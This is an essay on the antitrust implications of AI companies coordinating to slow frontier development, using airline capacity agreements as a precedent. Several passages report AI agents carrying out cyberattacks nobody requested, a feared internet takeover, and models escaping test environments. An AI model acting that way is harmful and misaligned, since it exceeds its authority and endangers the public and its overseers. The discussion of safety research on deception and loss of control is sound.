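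A simplified example shows why they wanted an agreement. Three airlines each fly ten flights a day on a route, and each airline's share of the passengers matches its share of the flights. Each day, 3,000 passengers pay $150 each, and a flight costs $10,000. If one airline drops three flights, it saves $30,000 but loses about 222 passengers and $33,300 in fares. If all three drop three flights and every passenger still flies, each airline saves $30,000 and loses no fares.

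The agreements gave the airlines fuller aircraft and lower costs. Passengers had fewer departures, and the airlines did not have to lower fares in return. An airline could also move its freed aircraft to a route outside the agreements and compete harder there. The Justice Department opposed the agreements, and Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee criticised them in its hearings on the Board. In July 1975 the Board refused to let them continue. Three years later Congress told it to reject any agreement that substantially reduced competition, unless the agreement met a serious transportation need or secured important public benefits that no alternative materially less harmful to competition could provide.

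### The request for a waiver

Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, 2026. He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as their employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He described some forms of the second step as "legally challenging".

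He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly supports Altman, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

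It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies wanted. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption in July for sharing information about threats. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

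Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. In September 2026, he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself, but the airline example shows why it might not, since a company that slows alone loses customers to those that carry on. The example also shows why regulators should be suspicious, because the airlines really did need an agreement and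 it still left passengers worse off.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of other subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort.

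Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement, particularly when the idea includes asking the government to act. The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors that neither a regulator nor Congress has approved. Even the airlines had to persuade the CAB before they could coordinate. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

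In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their proposed plan. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

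Another expert raised the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering could produce dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same objection. They would probably do better to ask Congress for a rule than to ask a court to excuse their agreement.

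### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei turned more clearly to legislation on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing the most advanced models. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

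Anthropic's June framework mainly covered releases and models already in use. The new plan would also let the government block a training run inside a company. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls this close to "a license to train". Amodei had earlier suggested limiting the computing power used for research into new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds, which a model could cross only if its safety and security had improved to match.

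The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

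We would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 from the airline example, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden. The gap is also awkward for Anthropic, which said the risk was serious enough for a law and then chose a wait less than a quarter as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

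OpenAI answered the same day with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Parekh points out that OpenAI named no government role, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks limits that keep evolving amount to no limits. The limits would also be harder to defend under antitrust law than Amodei's plan if the companies agreed on them among themselves.

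In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic's own safety standards are high enough, but supports two parts of its plan that would burden the company. States could pass stricter laws, and, as in the June framework, compliance would not shield a company from liability. An industry that wanted a federal law mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

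### Which kinds of cooperation restrict competition

"Slowing down together" can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they restrict competition.

| Arrangement | Effect on competition | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share information about attacks, failures and safeguards | Little, unless they also share release dates or research plans | None in the airline or trucking cases |
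| Companies use a common safety test | Little if the test is open to newcomers and no costlier than safety requires | The FAA's published design standards |
| Every company waits a fixed time | Direct, because nobody can win customers by being quicker | The thirty days' notice that truckers had to give of new rates |
| Companies limit computing power or capability | Direct, and lasting as long as the limit does | The airlines' agreements to cut flights |

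Antitrust law should be most lenient toward information sharing. If one developer finds that its models can break out of a secure test environment, its competitors should know, and telling them doesn't delay or worsen anyone's product. But companies could also use safety meetings to learn when rivals plan their next releases. A company that knows no competitor will release anything before March has less reason to hurry, even without an agreement to slow down. An exemption limited to information about threats and safeguards, with records that the antitrust agencies can inspect, would reduce that risk.

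A common test becomes restrictive if companies also agree to release nothing until every participant is satisfied with the results. Each participant could then veto its rivals' releases.

Limits on output also vary. A cap on computing power resembles the airline agreements because a company can't avoid it by being more careful. Amodei's preferred thresholds are closer to safety certification because a company that improved its safeguards could continue, provided the agency had published its requirements.

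### Whom a delay would favour

The same delay may affect companies differently. If every developer must wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it, a company that is three months behind stays three months behind. The leader keeps selling the best model on the market for as long as before, but all companies' customers get each improvement later.

A wait before a model can help build its successor is more complicated. Suppose the leader finishes a model today, its follower finishes an equally good one in 90 days, and each model doubles its owner's research speed. The table shows how much work each developer does over the next 180 days, measured in days of research at the old speed. The leader starts 90 days ahead.

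| Rule | Leader's work | Follower's work | Leader's lead after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 360 | 270 | 180 |
| Both wait 90 days | 270 | 180 | 180 |
| Only the leader waits 90 days | 270 | 270 | 90 |

An equal wait slows both companies but doesn't reduce the leader's advantage. If only the leader waits, the follower loses no further ground. The effect would therefore depend heavily on the law's wording. Anthropic's own commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A law with the same wording might exempt a follower whose model only matched the best one available, which would favour followers. A law that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would preserve the leader's position.

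Limits on capability help followers most, because the leader has to stop at the limit while the others catch up. This may be one reason a company in second place would support them. A cap on computing power that is the same for everyone would hold back the largest company, but a cap based on each company's current use would keep the smaller ones small.

Companies outside the arrangement would gain from all of these. The CAB's agreements could last because the Board also kept new airlines off the routes, so nobody could replace the missing flights. Nobody controls entry into AI this way. According to Parekh, American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, so a long delay could erase most of that lead. American companies that had agreed to slow down would then have a reason to ask for rules against anyone who had not, including newcomers and developers of open models.

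### The safety case and the companies' interest

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

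He also thinks companies could use a pause now to study deception and loss of control, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for such study. This answers the objection that companies would simply resume the race later. It is also a better reason than the airlines had, since nobody claimed that too many half-empty flights could cause a catastrophe. The argument is strongest for a pause that lets outside evaluators examine a new model before companies use it to develop the next one. It is weaker for a pause with no specified work, which might do little except protect the companies' profits.

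The case against the companies starts with their commercial interest in what they are asking for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which describes fairly well what American, TWA and United got from the CAB. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety works better when it is ahead, which gives him a safety argument for keeping a very lucrative lead.

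Anthropic has accepted some costs, including the training delay, without waiting for an exemption. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors may not have expected it to cost the company much, though the price had been volatile since the company went public that month.

There is little evidence of capture so far. The administration and Hawley rejected the exemption, and the harm to the public is uncertain because a delay might prevent a disaster. The companies' position on the details would be better evidence than their support for slowing down. A leading company would give up part of its advantage by backing a wait only for whoever was ahead, but it would keep that advantage if every newcomer faced the same wait.
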